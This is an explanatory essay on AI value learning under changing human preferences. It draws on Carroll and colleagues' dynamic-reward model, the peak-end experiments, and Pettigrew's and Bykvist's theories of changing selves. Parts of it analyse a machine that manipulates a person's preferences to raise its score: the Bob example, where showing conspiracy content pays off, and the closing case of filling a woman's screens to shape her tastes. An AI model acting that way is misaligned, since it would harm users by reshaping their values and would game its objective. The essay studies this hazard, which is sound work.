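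The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve examines a similar idea in the theory of welfare. He calls preferences "extended" if they rank alternatives that differ in a person's situation, her type of preferences, or both. For example, a woman may prefer being a contented teacher to being a contented banker. Voorhoeve argues that people have a central interest in having the preferences they want to have, so a theory that measures welfare by satisfied preferences should use extended ones. But extended preferences can change too, and he argues that this creates great difficulties for the measure. In particular, he thinks it is inadequate to judge such a change by how well it would satisfy the preferences the person would have afterwards.

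### The dynamic-reward model

Carroll and colleagues give this conflict a mathematical form. Their dynamic-reward model has five parts:

- a set of world states S;
- a set of reward parameters Θ, one of which describes the person at any given time;
- a set of actions A for the machine;
- a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that gives the probability of the next state and the next reward parameter after each action;
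- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for every θ in Θ.

Because θ can change, the machine can score the same event differently depending on which θ it uses. Carroll and colleagues interpret θ as the person's "cognitive state", meaning everything that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions. Informally, they define her reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would produce if used to find out how she would now evaluate every possible step. Running the technique on the same person 80 years apart would surely give different results.

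Some of the differences would be superficial. A man who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that his reward function has changed. A fixed ranking of whole lives can easily handle this case by favouring mornings with exactly one breakfast. Carroll and colleagues also think that a change of mind about the facts should generally not count as a change of reward. But current learning methods don't separate such factors from preferences, and separating them requires someone to decide what counts as a preference.

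A policy is a rule that tells the machine what to do in each situation. It is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected value of

Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

with the same θ at every step, regardless of how the person changes along the way. The model is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that she could come to have. The engineer's choice is an example if the machine can influence which life he leads. Keeping him in engineering is best by his present scores, and getting him into the monastery is best by the scores he would give as a monk.

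### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues illustrate normative ambiguity with a man called Bob. At each step, a machine can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the machine does nothing he returns to his natural state. In his natural state he scores being shown it at −100, and as a conspiracy theorist he scores it at 100. To keep the sums simple, suppose that doing nothing always scores 0. Over three steps, starting with Bob in his natural state, the totals are:

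| Machine's policy | By natural Bob's scores | By the conspiracy theorist's scores | By Bob's scores at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show him the content | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always show him the content | −300 | 300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

Natural Bob wants the machine never to show him this content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist wants it to show him the content every time, even if he stopped believing. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous. The last column shows the score when each step is judged by the preferences Bob has at that moment. Influencing him loses 100 at first and breaks even after two steps. Over any longer period, the best policy by this measure is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way.

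The machine in this example already knows both of Bob's reward functions and exactly how its actions change him. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that the difficulty comes from preferences changing, and that better methods of learning them would not remove it.

They acknowledge that the ambiguity depends on the numbers they chose. If the conspiracy theorist also gave the content a negative score, for instance because he was ashamed of his habit, both versions of Bob would want the machine to do nothing. The case is also easier to judge than it would be from the numbers alone, because most readers know what conspiracy content does to people and will side with natural Bob. If the numbers stayed the same but the machine instead made Bob practise the violin, which he hates until he becomes a violinist, many people would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues also note that a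 different story can make the influence seem desirable, and infer that one may not be able to tell from the structure of a case which objective is right.

### Why adding θ to the state does not help

Carroll and colleagues hold, in an appendix, that the ambiguity about which policy is best would remain even if the state included Bob's θ. The state in an ordinary decision problem can include anything that matters, so θ could be part of it. The machine would then need only one reward function, R(s, θ, a, s′), whose scores depend on what Bob is like at the time.

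The new function needs a score for showing the content to Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist. If the designers use the conspiracy theorist's own score, they enter 100, and over three or more steps the best policy is to show him the content every time. If they use natural Bob's score, they enter −100, and the best policy is never to show it. Both reward functions are valid and include θ in the state, but to write either one, the designers have to choose which Bob's ranking counts.

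The same goes for a ranking of whole lives. Carroll and colleagues write a complete history, ξ, as a list of every state, reward parameter and action, and represent an objective as a utility function U(ξ). Such a function can directly score a history in which Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, including the change itself. Once the designers have picked a U, the machine faces an ordinary decision problem again, though it may have to remember the past. In effect, the whole-lives reply is that U should be the person's own ranking, but natural Bob and the conspiracy theorist would provide different rankings.

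One objection to the example favours the reply. The model's reward functions score steps from one state of the world to the next, and none directly scores a change from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a person can express a preference about being influenced only indirectly. Bob's two selves might agree if they could rank complete histories, since a conspiracy theorist might regret how he became one. But he might equally think that he had come to see the truth, and then the two rankings would still conflict.

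Carroll and colleagues also consider whether a person has a single "true reward function" that combines the interests of all her selves. They doubt it, but assume for the sake of argument that she does. A machine could find this function in two ways. It could correct her ordinary feedback for every bias and every inconsistency over time, but Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result is an obstacle to this. Or it could learn from unbiased feedback, if someone put her in a position to give it. Carroll and colleagues compare this second method to ideal observer theory in ethics, which evaluates things as a fully informed person with a vivid imagination would. The viewer of Russell's two films is a modest version of this ideal observer, and Carroll and colleagues think nobody can become a perfect one.

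### How well people foresee their own changes

Nobody can watch a complete film of their future, so evidence on whether people could rank such films has to be indirect. The best-known finding is the "end-of-history illusion", which the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described in the journal *Science* in 2013. They studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years, while others predicted how much these would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for instance, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. At every age, people reported more change than those ten years younger predicted.

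In a smaller study of 170 people, the same researchers asked some participants what they would pay today to see their favourite band from ten years earlier, and the average answer was $80. They asked others what they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years, and the average was $129. If people misjudge how long they will like a band, they may also misjudge how long they will want a career.

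The larger comparison is open to more than one interpretation. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, although the researchers used data from a separate group tested twice, about ten years apart, to argue that memory wasn't the whole explanation. An unbiased forecaster can also appear to suffer from the illusion. Suppose a woman scores 4 on a scale of sociability and is equally likely to score 3 or 5 in ten years. Her best guess is 4, so she predicts no change, although she is certain to change by a full point. This statistical objection is weaker for the ticket prices, because someone who knew that her taste might change in any direction would offer less for a band she might no longer like.

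The most important question for the whole-lives reply is whether people misjudge lives in which they themselves would be different. The psychologist Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) asked 49 kidney patients on dialysis and 49 healthy people to report their moods repeatedly over a week. The patients were about as happy as the healthy people, who had expected life on dialysis to be much worse. If the healthy people had ranked possible lives, they would therefore have placed life on dialysis too low, at least judged by mood.

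People do not adapt to everything. In a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, 29 paralysed accident victims averaged 2.96 for present happiness on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.82 for the 22 people in the comparison group. The study is nonetheless often cited as evidence that such victims become as happy as anyone else. Richard Lucas (2007) followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons from before they became disabled to years afterwards. He found that their satisfaction fell considerably and recovered little over time. How far a healthy person underrates life with a disability therefore depends on the condition, so a machine could not correct her ranking with one general rule.

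The philosopher L. A. Paul makes a more radical argument in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, she argues, teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child, and a fanciful one is becoming a vampire. Before the experience, a person doesn't know what it would be like, so she cannot assign it a value by imagining it. And if it will change her core preferences, it isn't clear that her present ones should decide. On this view the person can't give the two lives scores, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem can't be applied.

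Paul's problem may still arise in Russell's thought experiment, although his films seem to avoid it by providing a virtual experience. If Paul is right, a film that really conveyed what it is like to be a parent might change the viewer as parenthood does. She would then rank the two lives as a parent would, and her answer would not show how she ranked them before the film. A film that didn't change her might leave out what she needed to know.

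A related worry is that people may have no ranking of unfamiliar cases. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute about his research agenda, Stuart Armstrong says that people don't have preferences over situations they have never considered. He treats this as a reason not to stray too far from the normal range of human life, since he expects very bad outcomes to be more likely where preferences are poorly defined. His view is consistent with Russell's weaker claim about catastrophes, but not with the idea that adults already have a ranking of all possible lives.

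The best reply to Paul treats the unknown value of an experience as one more uncertainty. A woman who can't imagine parenthood can still ask parents, and if nine in ten people like her give their new life a high score and one in ten a low one, she can calculate the expected value of becoming a parent. Richard Pettigrew has defended this approach, and a machine with information about millions of lives could apply it far better than she could. Paul objects that someone who decides this way treats herself as a statistic instead of making the choice her own. Paul suggests choosing such an experience to discover who one will become.

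The calculation works best for someone whose values stay the same and who only lacks information about what an experience is like. The engineer's case is harder because his values would change. If he asks a hundred monks to rate their lives, most may say 12, and he can believe them all. He would learn a lot about how he would feel in the monastery, but he already expected to be happy there when he rated that life a 4.

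## The experiencing self and the remembering self

If the engineer asks a hundred monks to rate their lives, they will answer from memory, and people's memories of an experience can differ systematically from how it felt at the time. Daniel Kahneman describes this as a conflict between a person's experiencing self, who lives through each moment and can say whether it hurts now, and the remembering self, who looks back and can say how it was on the whole.

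In his 2019 slides, Russell puts the "two selves" under the heading "inconsistent, non-additive, memory-laden preferences", and lists plastic preferences separately. Memory-laden preferences don't fit the assistance game's sum of rewards. Memory also matters because the machine learns from people's choices, which they often base on what they remember.

### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put each hand in painfully cold water, one at a time. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way with the other hand but continued for another 30 seconds, while the researchers secretly warmed the water by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. The students reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. They expected a third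 trial, and the researchers let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. The researchers explain this by the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge an episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments. Suppose discomfort is 8 for the first 60 seconds and 5 for the last 30, which is close to what the students reported on average.

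| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total discomfort | 8 × 60 = 480 | 480 + 5 × 30 = 630 |
| Average of worst and last moments | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 | (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5 |
| Average over the whole trial | 480 / 60 = 8 | 630 / 90 = 7 |

The long trial involves more total discomfort, but it is better by both the peak-end rule and the plain average. The students' choices therefore show that most of them were not minimising their total discomfort, but don't prove that they gave special weight to the worst and last moments.

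Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more at the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat it. The other 11, who had felt little or no relief, split almost evenly. Seventeen of the 32 knew the long trial had lasted longer, but knowing this had little to do with what students chose. Most also wrongly said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. The researchers repeated the experiment without the discomfort scale, in case constant reporting had drawn attention to particular moments, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

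Kahneman and colleagues call this choice a mistake. They think the students relied on their memories to judge which trial had been less bad, rather than accepting extra pain in order to have a better memory. They doubt that a student would have kept his hand in the water if someone had offered him a dry towel after 60 seconds.

### The colonoscopy studies

Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier found a similar pattern in hospital patients. In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (1996), they studied 154 people undergoing colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube, and 133 undergoing lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients reported their pain during the procedure and judged the total pain afterwards. Their judgements correlated strongly with their worst pain and with their pain in the last three minutes. The colonoscopies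 lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but patients did not remember the long ones as particularly bad.

*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) then tested whether doctors could improve these memories. The researchers randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. The extra time was uncomfortable, but less so than what came before.

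| | Ordinary procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Total discomfort as remembered (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Patients who later had another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The extended procedure clearly left milder memories. The difference in return rates over about five years was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and its findings.

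This trial establishes that a gentler ending improves the memory of a procedure. It doesn't show that people remember more pain as less, although popular accounts often treat it as a larger version of the cold-water experiment. The extended procedure lasted less than a minute longer on average, and the difference could be due to chance. Multiplying average pain by duration gives about 99 for the ordinary procedure and 97 for the extended one, so the patients with milder memories probably did not suffer more in total.

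### Doubts about the peak-end rule

In the 2003 trial, patients' memories correlated more closely with their average pain (0.56) than with their worst pain (0.44) or their final pain (0.33), and only weakly with duration (0.10). Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's later judgements. The plain average correlated about as strongly, and duration had essentially no effect. *Mental effort and discomfort* (2018) finds that the average, the worst moment and the last moment each help predict how people remember a demanding mental task, but the total does not.

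The rule also seems to apply less well over longer periods. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the worst and last moments predict people's judgements less well after three to seven weeks, when people rely more on their general knowledge of that kind of event. When people judge a whole day, the best predictor is their average feeling, with longer parts of the day counting for more, and they largely ignore how the day ended.

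Letting a machine plan someone's career with the peak-end formula would therefore be rash. But the conflict between the two selves doesn't depend on that formula. An hour of mild pleasure at the end of a wonderful day raises the day's total pleasure but lowers its average, so someone who remembers the average will still disagree with someone who adds up the moments about whether that hour improved the day.

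### What a machine would infer

Suppose a machine watches a student choose the long trial and assumes that he adds up rewards. Write r₁₄ for the reward he gets from each second in the colder water and r₁₅ for each second in the warmer water. His choice then implies

60 r₁₄ + 30 r₁₅ > 60 r₁₄, and therefore r₁₅ > 0.

The machine infers that he enjoys having his hand in water at 15 °C, and it may arrange for more. If he keeps choosing the long trial, the machine will become more confident in that inference.

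Machine-learning researchers have begun to drop this assumption. *Preference Transformer* (2023) notes that earlier work usually assumed that people judge a sequence of events by an equally weighted sum of rewards. It instead uses a weighted sum, Σ wₜ rₜ, in which the machine learns each moment's weight wₜ as well as its reward rₜ. The peak-end rule fits this form, with half the weight on the worst moment and half on the last. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lets earlier events affect how a person scores later ones. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) draws on the peak-end rule to interpret a person's interruptions of a machine. One of its two hypotheses is that her opinion of what the machine is doing rises to a peak and then falls until she steps in.

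A machine with this kind of model could predict the student's choice without concluding that he likes cold water. It would still have to decide whether to give him the long trial.

### Whether experience or memory should count

If only experience counts, the machine should let him take his hand out after 60 seconds, but if only memory counts, it should keep his hand in for another 30 seconds and warm the water.

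The argument for experience is that moments are what a person lives through. According to Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), the rule that extra misery makes an experience worse "has the force of a logical principle". In their example of painful daily injections, it is natural to say that nine are worse than seven by the pain of two more. On this view, memory measures experience poorly, and a machine that could track a person's feelings from second to second would have a more accurate record of how an episode went than she does. Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds* quotes Kahneman calling the confusion of an experience with the memory of it "a compelling cognitive illusion".

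Defenders of memory can reply that people plan their lives and judge them by what they remember. The memory of an unpleasant hour can trouble someone for years and change what she does. In the 2003 trial, Redelmeier and colleagues found that 45% of the patients who ranked colonoscopy as the worst on a list of unpleasant experiences came back for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. Such memories could lead some patients to miss an early diagnosis of cancer. Kahneman himself saw merit in this view, saying in an interview quoted in *daniel kahneman* (2017) that people want good memories and "a good story about their life".

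The argument is strongest where memory preserves something that a record of feelings would leave out. A mountaineer may be cold and frightened for most of a climb and still consider it the best week of her life because of what it meant to her. She isn't making the students' mistake, because she could easily explain why the climb was worth the discomfort, while they gave no reason to think the long trial had any merit.

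Either standard gives bad results if a capable machine follows it alone. Suppose a machine plans a two-week holiday for a woman who rates each day from 0 to 10 and remembers holidays by their best and last days. Thirteen days at 2 followed by one at 9 total only 35 but leave her with a memory worth 9, while fourteen days at 7 total 98 but leave a memory worth 7. If the machine maximizes only the value of her memory, it will choose the first holiday, even though most of it is miserable, and a drug that altered the memory directly might score higher still. If it maximizes only the total, it will give up any achievement for enough extra hours of mild comfort.

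Doctors already face a version of this choice. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether they should prolong a patient's pain if she will then judge the whole episode less bad. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that they should not do this without telling her, because the extra pain is likely to matter to her and she cannot refuse what she doesn't know about. But telling her might weaken the effect.

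Asking for her consent doesn't settle the matter either, because the answer depends on when the doctor asks. Kahneman and colleagues expect few patients would agree in advance to more pain just to improve a memory. But they expect most patients who had been through both versions would choose the longer one. People normally give more weight to a choice based on personal experience. A machine that asked permission before acting would face the same difficulty.

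### Giving weight to both

The obvious compromise is to count both experience and memory, and to let each person's ranking of whole lives determine how much each matters. Let the badness of an episode be its total discomfort plus m times the discomfort the person remembers, where m expresses how much the memory matters to them. The badness is then 480 + 8m for the short trial and 630 + 6.5m for the long trial, which are equal when m is 100. The short trial is better when m is lower (640 against 760 if m is 20), and the long trial is better when m is higher (1,930 against 2,080 if m is 200).

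This answer is attractive because it describes one person with two concerns, much as she might care about both her health and her work, and the machine has no reason to sacrifice either completely. A mountaineer can have a high m for climbs and a low one for dental treatment.

It is unclear how the machine should learn m. If it asks the students beforehand, most will presumably refuse the extra pain, which implies that m is below 100. If it infers m from their choices afterwards, it will conclude that m is above 100 for most of them, although Kahneman and colleagues found no sign that the students were trading pain for a better memory. To avoid treating this error as a value, the machine needs an assumption about when ignoring duration is a mistake, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

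Someone also has to decide which memory counts. A woman may look back on a climb with relief that evening and with pride twenty years later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to assess a course of events partly by whether the person endorses it at the end. It acknowledges that the result depends on which moment is treated as the end, and that choosing how to measure endorsement involves value judgements.

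Russell's two films raise a further problem, because someone who ranks two lives after watching both films is judging from memory. Fredrickson and Kahneman tested such judgements on a small scale by showing people short, plotless films, from penguins at play to an amputation, some in versions three times as long as others. People's overall ratings depended on the most intense and the last moments, and the length of the film made no independent difference.

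The psychologists Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi found something similar for entire lives in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001). When they added some mildly pleasant years to the description of a very happy life, people rated the life lower. That may be a considered view that a life is better if it ends while it is still very happy, or it may be the same mistake people made in the cold-water experiment. A machine cannot work out which it is from the ranking alone, but the answer could determine whether it helps someone live another five years.

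### A conflict without any change of taste

A thought experiment in Rationally Speaking (2012) asks where the reader would go on holiday, and where they would go if they would lose all memory of the trip on returning home. The post's author would choose a challenging backpacking trip in the first case and a tropical beach in the second. His liking for mountains and for beaches is the same in both cases. The cold-water students presumably disliked cold water as much after the trials as before. In the notation of the assistance game, even if θ stayed the same throughout and the machine knew exactly how each moment felt, the question of how to combine the moments would remain.

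For the same reason, agreeing on how much memory should count would not solve the problem of changing preferences. Suppose the engineer and the monk agree on a value for m. They would still disagree about the decade in the monastery, because the engineer would look back on ten years of prayer as a waste and the monk looks back on them as the best of his life. Applying the formula requires someone's assessment of those years, and the two men give different ones.

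## Weighing a person's past, present and future selves

A machine could give weight to both the engineer's and the monk's preferences when they disagree about the monastery and neither has made a mistake. Pettigrew (2018) defends this idea and gives a formula for it in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of the book he published in 2020. He had spent over a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that as a parent he would have less time for his friends, and he disliked that. But he had watched friends become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with him. In a later blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes himself as "an aggregate of different selves with different values" and asks how such a group should decide.

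Russell cites the book in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, but he does not explain how a machine would apply it.

### The weighted sum

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to stay in her home town or move to a city. Her past self loved the town. Her present self leans towards the city, and her future self will prefer it more strongly, wherever she lives. Assume for now that all three selves score the two lives on the same scale.

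| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 4.4 |
| Moving | 0 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 5.6 |

If every self counts equally, she should stay, by 16 to 14, because her past self cared about the town strongly enough to outweigh the other two selves' preference for moving. If her past self has a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each, she should move, by 5.6 to 4.4. When the present and future selves share the remaining weight equally, she should move if the past self's weight is below 2/7, or about 0.29.

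Pettigrew's general formula also covers uncertainty. An option a may lead to various states s, and each state specifies how the world turns out and what the person values at each time in it. The value of the option is

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · Σ_i α_{s,i} · U_{s,i}(s),

where P(s | a) is the probability she now gives to s if she chooses a, U_{s,i} is the utility function of her self at time i in that state, and α_{s,i} is the weight of that self. In every state the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In the terms of the dynamic-reward model, each self has its own θ, and the formula averages their scores.

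Pettigrew takes the probabilities from the person's present self alone. He argues that all her selves aim at the truth when they form beliefs, and that her present beliefs should already include whatever she learned earlier. Utilities have no such shared aim unless one set of values is objectively correct, which he doubts. Similarly, members of a group have a complaint if someone decides for them using only her own values, but not if she relies on her own beliefs and those are the best informed.

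The formula can rank options differently depending on how finely the outcomes are divided. To avoid this, Pettigrew describes outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about.

### Why average the scores

There are many other ways to combine scores, such as taking the median. Pettigrew's argument for weighted averages is that a compromise shouldn't be further from the members' views than it has to be. He calls this the principle of minimal mutilation.

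Suppose someone proposes scores of 5 for staying and 3 for moving as a compromise between the three selves. If we plot each pair of scores as a point, this proposal is about 5.8 from the past self, 3.2 from the present self and 5.8 from the future self. A compromise of 6 for staying and 4 for moving is closer to all three, at about 5.7, 2.8 and 5.7, so none of them could object to replacing the first compromise with the second.

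The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that any compromise other than a weighted average has an alternative that is closer to every member, and that no weighted average has one. The proof uses ordinary straight-line distance. To justify using this distance for values as well as for points in space, Pettigrew lists five conditions that a measure of distance should satisfy. One is that if two people rank two options in the same order and one of them swaps her scores for those options, the distance between the two people should increase.

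Pettigrew admits that this doesn't settle the matter, because other methods have other attractive properties and impossibility theorems show that no method has them all. The argument also doesn't determine the weights. A weighted average can give the present self a weight of 1 and the others 0, so someone who thinks that only the present self matters can accept the proof.

### Putting the selves on one scale

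The totals above are meaningful only if a point is worth the same to each self, but each self's scale is as arbitrary as the engineer's and the monk's. If the future self doubles her scores to 4 for staying and 16 for moving, the equal-weight totals become 18 and 22, so the woman should now move.

An obvious remedy is to score the worst outcome each self can imagine as 0 and the best as 1. If staying and moving were these two extremes for every self, staying would score 1 for the past self and 0 for the present and future selves, and moving would score the reverse. Adding the scores would amount to a majority vote, so the strength of the past self's attachment would no longer matter. Pettigrew objects that under this rule people could make their lives go better by imagining worse ones. For example, a man who imagines ever more horrible tortures keeps lowering the bottom of his scale, which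 raises his score for a lemon ice cream.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested using empathy to compare people. The woman would ask herself whether she would rather be her present self living in the town or her future self living there. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this reliably when their values will change a great deal, which is when they most need to.

Another approach is to find something she values equally at both times, such as getting chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla. This fixes the size of a point but not the zero of the scale. If the same selves exist whatever she chooses, the zero doesn't matter, because adding 5 to the future self's scores for both staying and moving raises both totals by the same amount. But if staying and moving would produce different future selves, adding 5 to the scores of one of them changes only one total and can reverse the result.

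Pettigrew therefore asks people to compare differences. The woman now scores moving at 6 and staying at 4, a difference of 2 points. Suppose she judges that her liking for the city will grow by that amount and her liking for the town will shrink by the same amount. On her present scale, her future scores are then 8 for moving and 2 for staying. Two such judgements are enough to fix both the size of a point and the zero.

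This seems the most workable of the proposals, but a machine can't make these judgements by watching what people choose, because scaling all of a self's scores up or down doesn't change its choices. The machine has to ask, and whoever answers is one of the selves whose claims it is weighing. Her future self, for example, might say that she likes the city twice as much as she used to. The evidence that people underestimate how much they will change is a reason to distrust her present answer, and the evidence about memory is a reason to distrust her later one.

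### How much each self should count

Pettigrew finds almost no weights irrational. He offers considerations that a person might reflect on when setting the weights, most of them from the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit argued that being the same person matters less than being psychologically connected, for example by shared memories, beliefs and values.

In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He fears losing his ideals, so he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she should refuse. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, but the older man is so different from the young socialist that he may not be entitled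 to release her.

Pettigrew concludes that a person may reasonably give more weight to a past or future self whose values are closer to her present ones. In the example about moving, the distance between her present scores and her future self's is about 2.8, compared with 8.5 for her past self's, so her future self should have more weight than her past self. He would compare only the scores that bear on the decision. If two selves agree about where to live, their disagreement about who should be prime minister should not affect their weights in a decision about where to live.

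Pettigrew objects that giving all selves the same weight, though it may seem fairer, would alienate people from their own decisions. A woman of thirty may share hardly any memories or values with herself at eighty. If she has to count that self as much as her present one, the decision may seem to her like someone else's.

But favouring the present self has a drawback, because the weights shift as time passes. Suppose a friend offers a man a free ticket to *In the Heights*, or one to *Hamilton* for a small payment. In the morning he prefers *Hamilton* and pays. In the afternoon he prefers *In the Heights* and pays again to swap. He ends up with a ticket he could have had for nothing. Economists often treat this vulnerability as a sign of irrationality. Pettigrew replies that no alternative set of preferences would serve him better by the standards of both the morning and the afternoon. That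 is a good answer for someone whose values really change, but it gives a machine's designers no rule for choosing between the morning's standards and the afternoon's.

Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, finds that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now but knows that after he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should sign, since his present values are closer to him than his future ones. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will later want to give the money away. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably choose charity, because her later values are morally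 better.

The theory can allow this if Fernanda gives more weight to morally better preferences. Burri points out that it can allow almost anything, since people are free to add considerations of their own. She still recommends the book, because she believes no work in decision theory can do much better. A person can accept that and use the formula as an aid to reflection, but a machine needs actual numbers. If its designers choose the weights, they decide how much a woman's youth or old age should count in her own life. If she chooses them, her present self decides, and the engineer and the monk would probably choose differently.

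### Desires a person has given up

When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, Parfit writes that this desire "was not conditional on its own persistence", meaning that he wanted to be a poet whether or not he would still want it later. By the time he wrote the passage, he no longer wanted to be a poet, and he asked whether his old desire gave him any reason to write poems.

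In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit uses past desires to challenge the view that people should care equally about every part of their lives. If the timing of a desire makes no difference, a man's youthful wish to be a poet should count as much as his present wishes, which few people believe. If past desires don't count, timing does matter, and it becomes harder to object to someone who cares only about what she wants now.

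The philosopher Richard Brandt took the second option, since he thought it strange to decide partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Parfit and James Griffin suggested a counterexample in which a lifelong atheist, terrified on his deathbed, wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't send for one, which seems to show that his past values count. Pettigrew doubts this, because he thinks the man probably still has his old values and is merely tempted to act against them. But if a woman had sincerely converted shortly before a fatal car accident, most people would see nothing wrong with her calling a priest.

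Pettigrew's own argument starts from what one person can owe another. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and hoped that she would go to university. Her grandmother has since died, and Roshni is leaning slightly against going. It seems reasonable for her to let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. Blandine is in a similar position towards her own past selves. For years she wanted to be a musician, and she gave up evenings with her friends to practise and to study, so that she could earn a living. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to become a physicist. She owes her place at university to the sacrifices of past selves who cared about music, and Pettigrew argues that she has to give their values some weight.

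He sets several conditions on this obligation. The benefit must be just, and the minimum weight grows with the size of the sacrifice. The sacrifice must also be real, so someone who gives something up to create a debt has made an investment and is owed nothing. In the example about moving, suppose the past self took a second job to pay for the house in the town. If that raised the past self's weight from 0.2 to 0.3, the woman should stay.

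The two cases differ because Roshni's grandmother never gave up her hopes, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew answers that each of Blandine's past selves kept its values for as long as it existed. This answer works only for someone who takes the comparison of a person to a group quite literally. If Blandine sees herself as one person who changed her mind, she can regard the hours of practice as her own to disregard.

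### The case for the present self alone

The simplest alternative is to give the present self all the weight. Its defenders can point out that a person's present preferences may already include concern for their future selves. Pettigrew describes a pension scheme that offers a trip to a theme park at the age of ninety. A man who loves roller coasters today can refuse it because he cares now about what he will enjoy at ninety. He doesn't have to compare different selves' preferences on one scale or give any weight to a self he finds repugnant.

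The drawback is that the machine considers the future self only as much as the present self does. If a man of twenty doesn't care what happens to him at seventy, a machine that serves only his present self has no reason to protect his health or his savings. He may have every right to neglect himself, but it is harder to justify a machine that helps him do it. If the machine works for him for fifty years, it also has to decide which self's preferences count as present, as in the case of the engineer who became a monk.

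### Judging a life by how it feels to lead it

The philosopher Krister Bykvist starts from a case in which waiting for the future self's opinion doesn't help. A woman considering marriage knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, argues that she should decide by how she would feel about each life while leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant.

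| | Her score for being married | Her score for being single |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 5 | 7 |
| If she stays single | 8 | −3 |

Bykvist's rule compares only the 5 she would give her marriage while married with the −3 she would give single life while single, so she should marry. It ignores the 7 and the 8, which reflect her envy of the life she isn't living. This is a sensible way to make a choice that she would otherwise regret whatever she did. Pettigrew's formula similarly includes only the scores that the selves in each state give to that state. Bykvist's rule still needs a common scale, because the 5 and the −3 come from selves with different preferences.

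In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns of a deeper problem. When a woman's preferences depend on what she chooses, accepting two natural ideas together threatens to produce incoherence. The first is that her preferences determine what is better for her, and the second is that her desires determine what is good for her. The table suggests how the two could conflict. Once she is married, single life is better for her because she prefers it. But she would want married life while leading it, which makes it good for her, and she would be averse to single life while leading it, which makes it bad for her, so a bad life would be better for her than a good one.

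### When the machine's choice creates the future self

So far the woman's future self has been the same wherever she lives. Now suppose a machine can influence her tastes. If she stays, it can fill her screens with stories about lonely people in cities until she is so attached to the town that she scores staying at 9.

| Machine's plan | Past self | Present self | Future self | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 |
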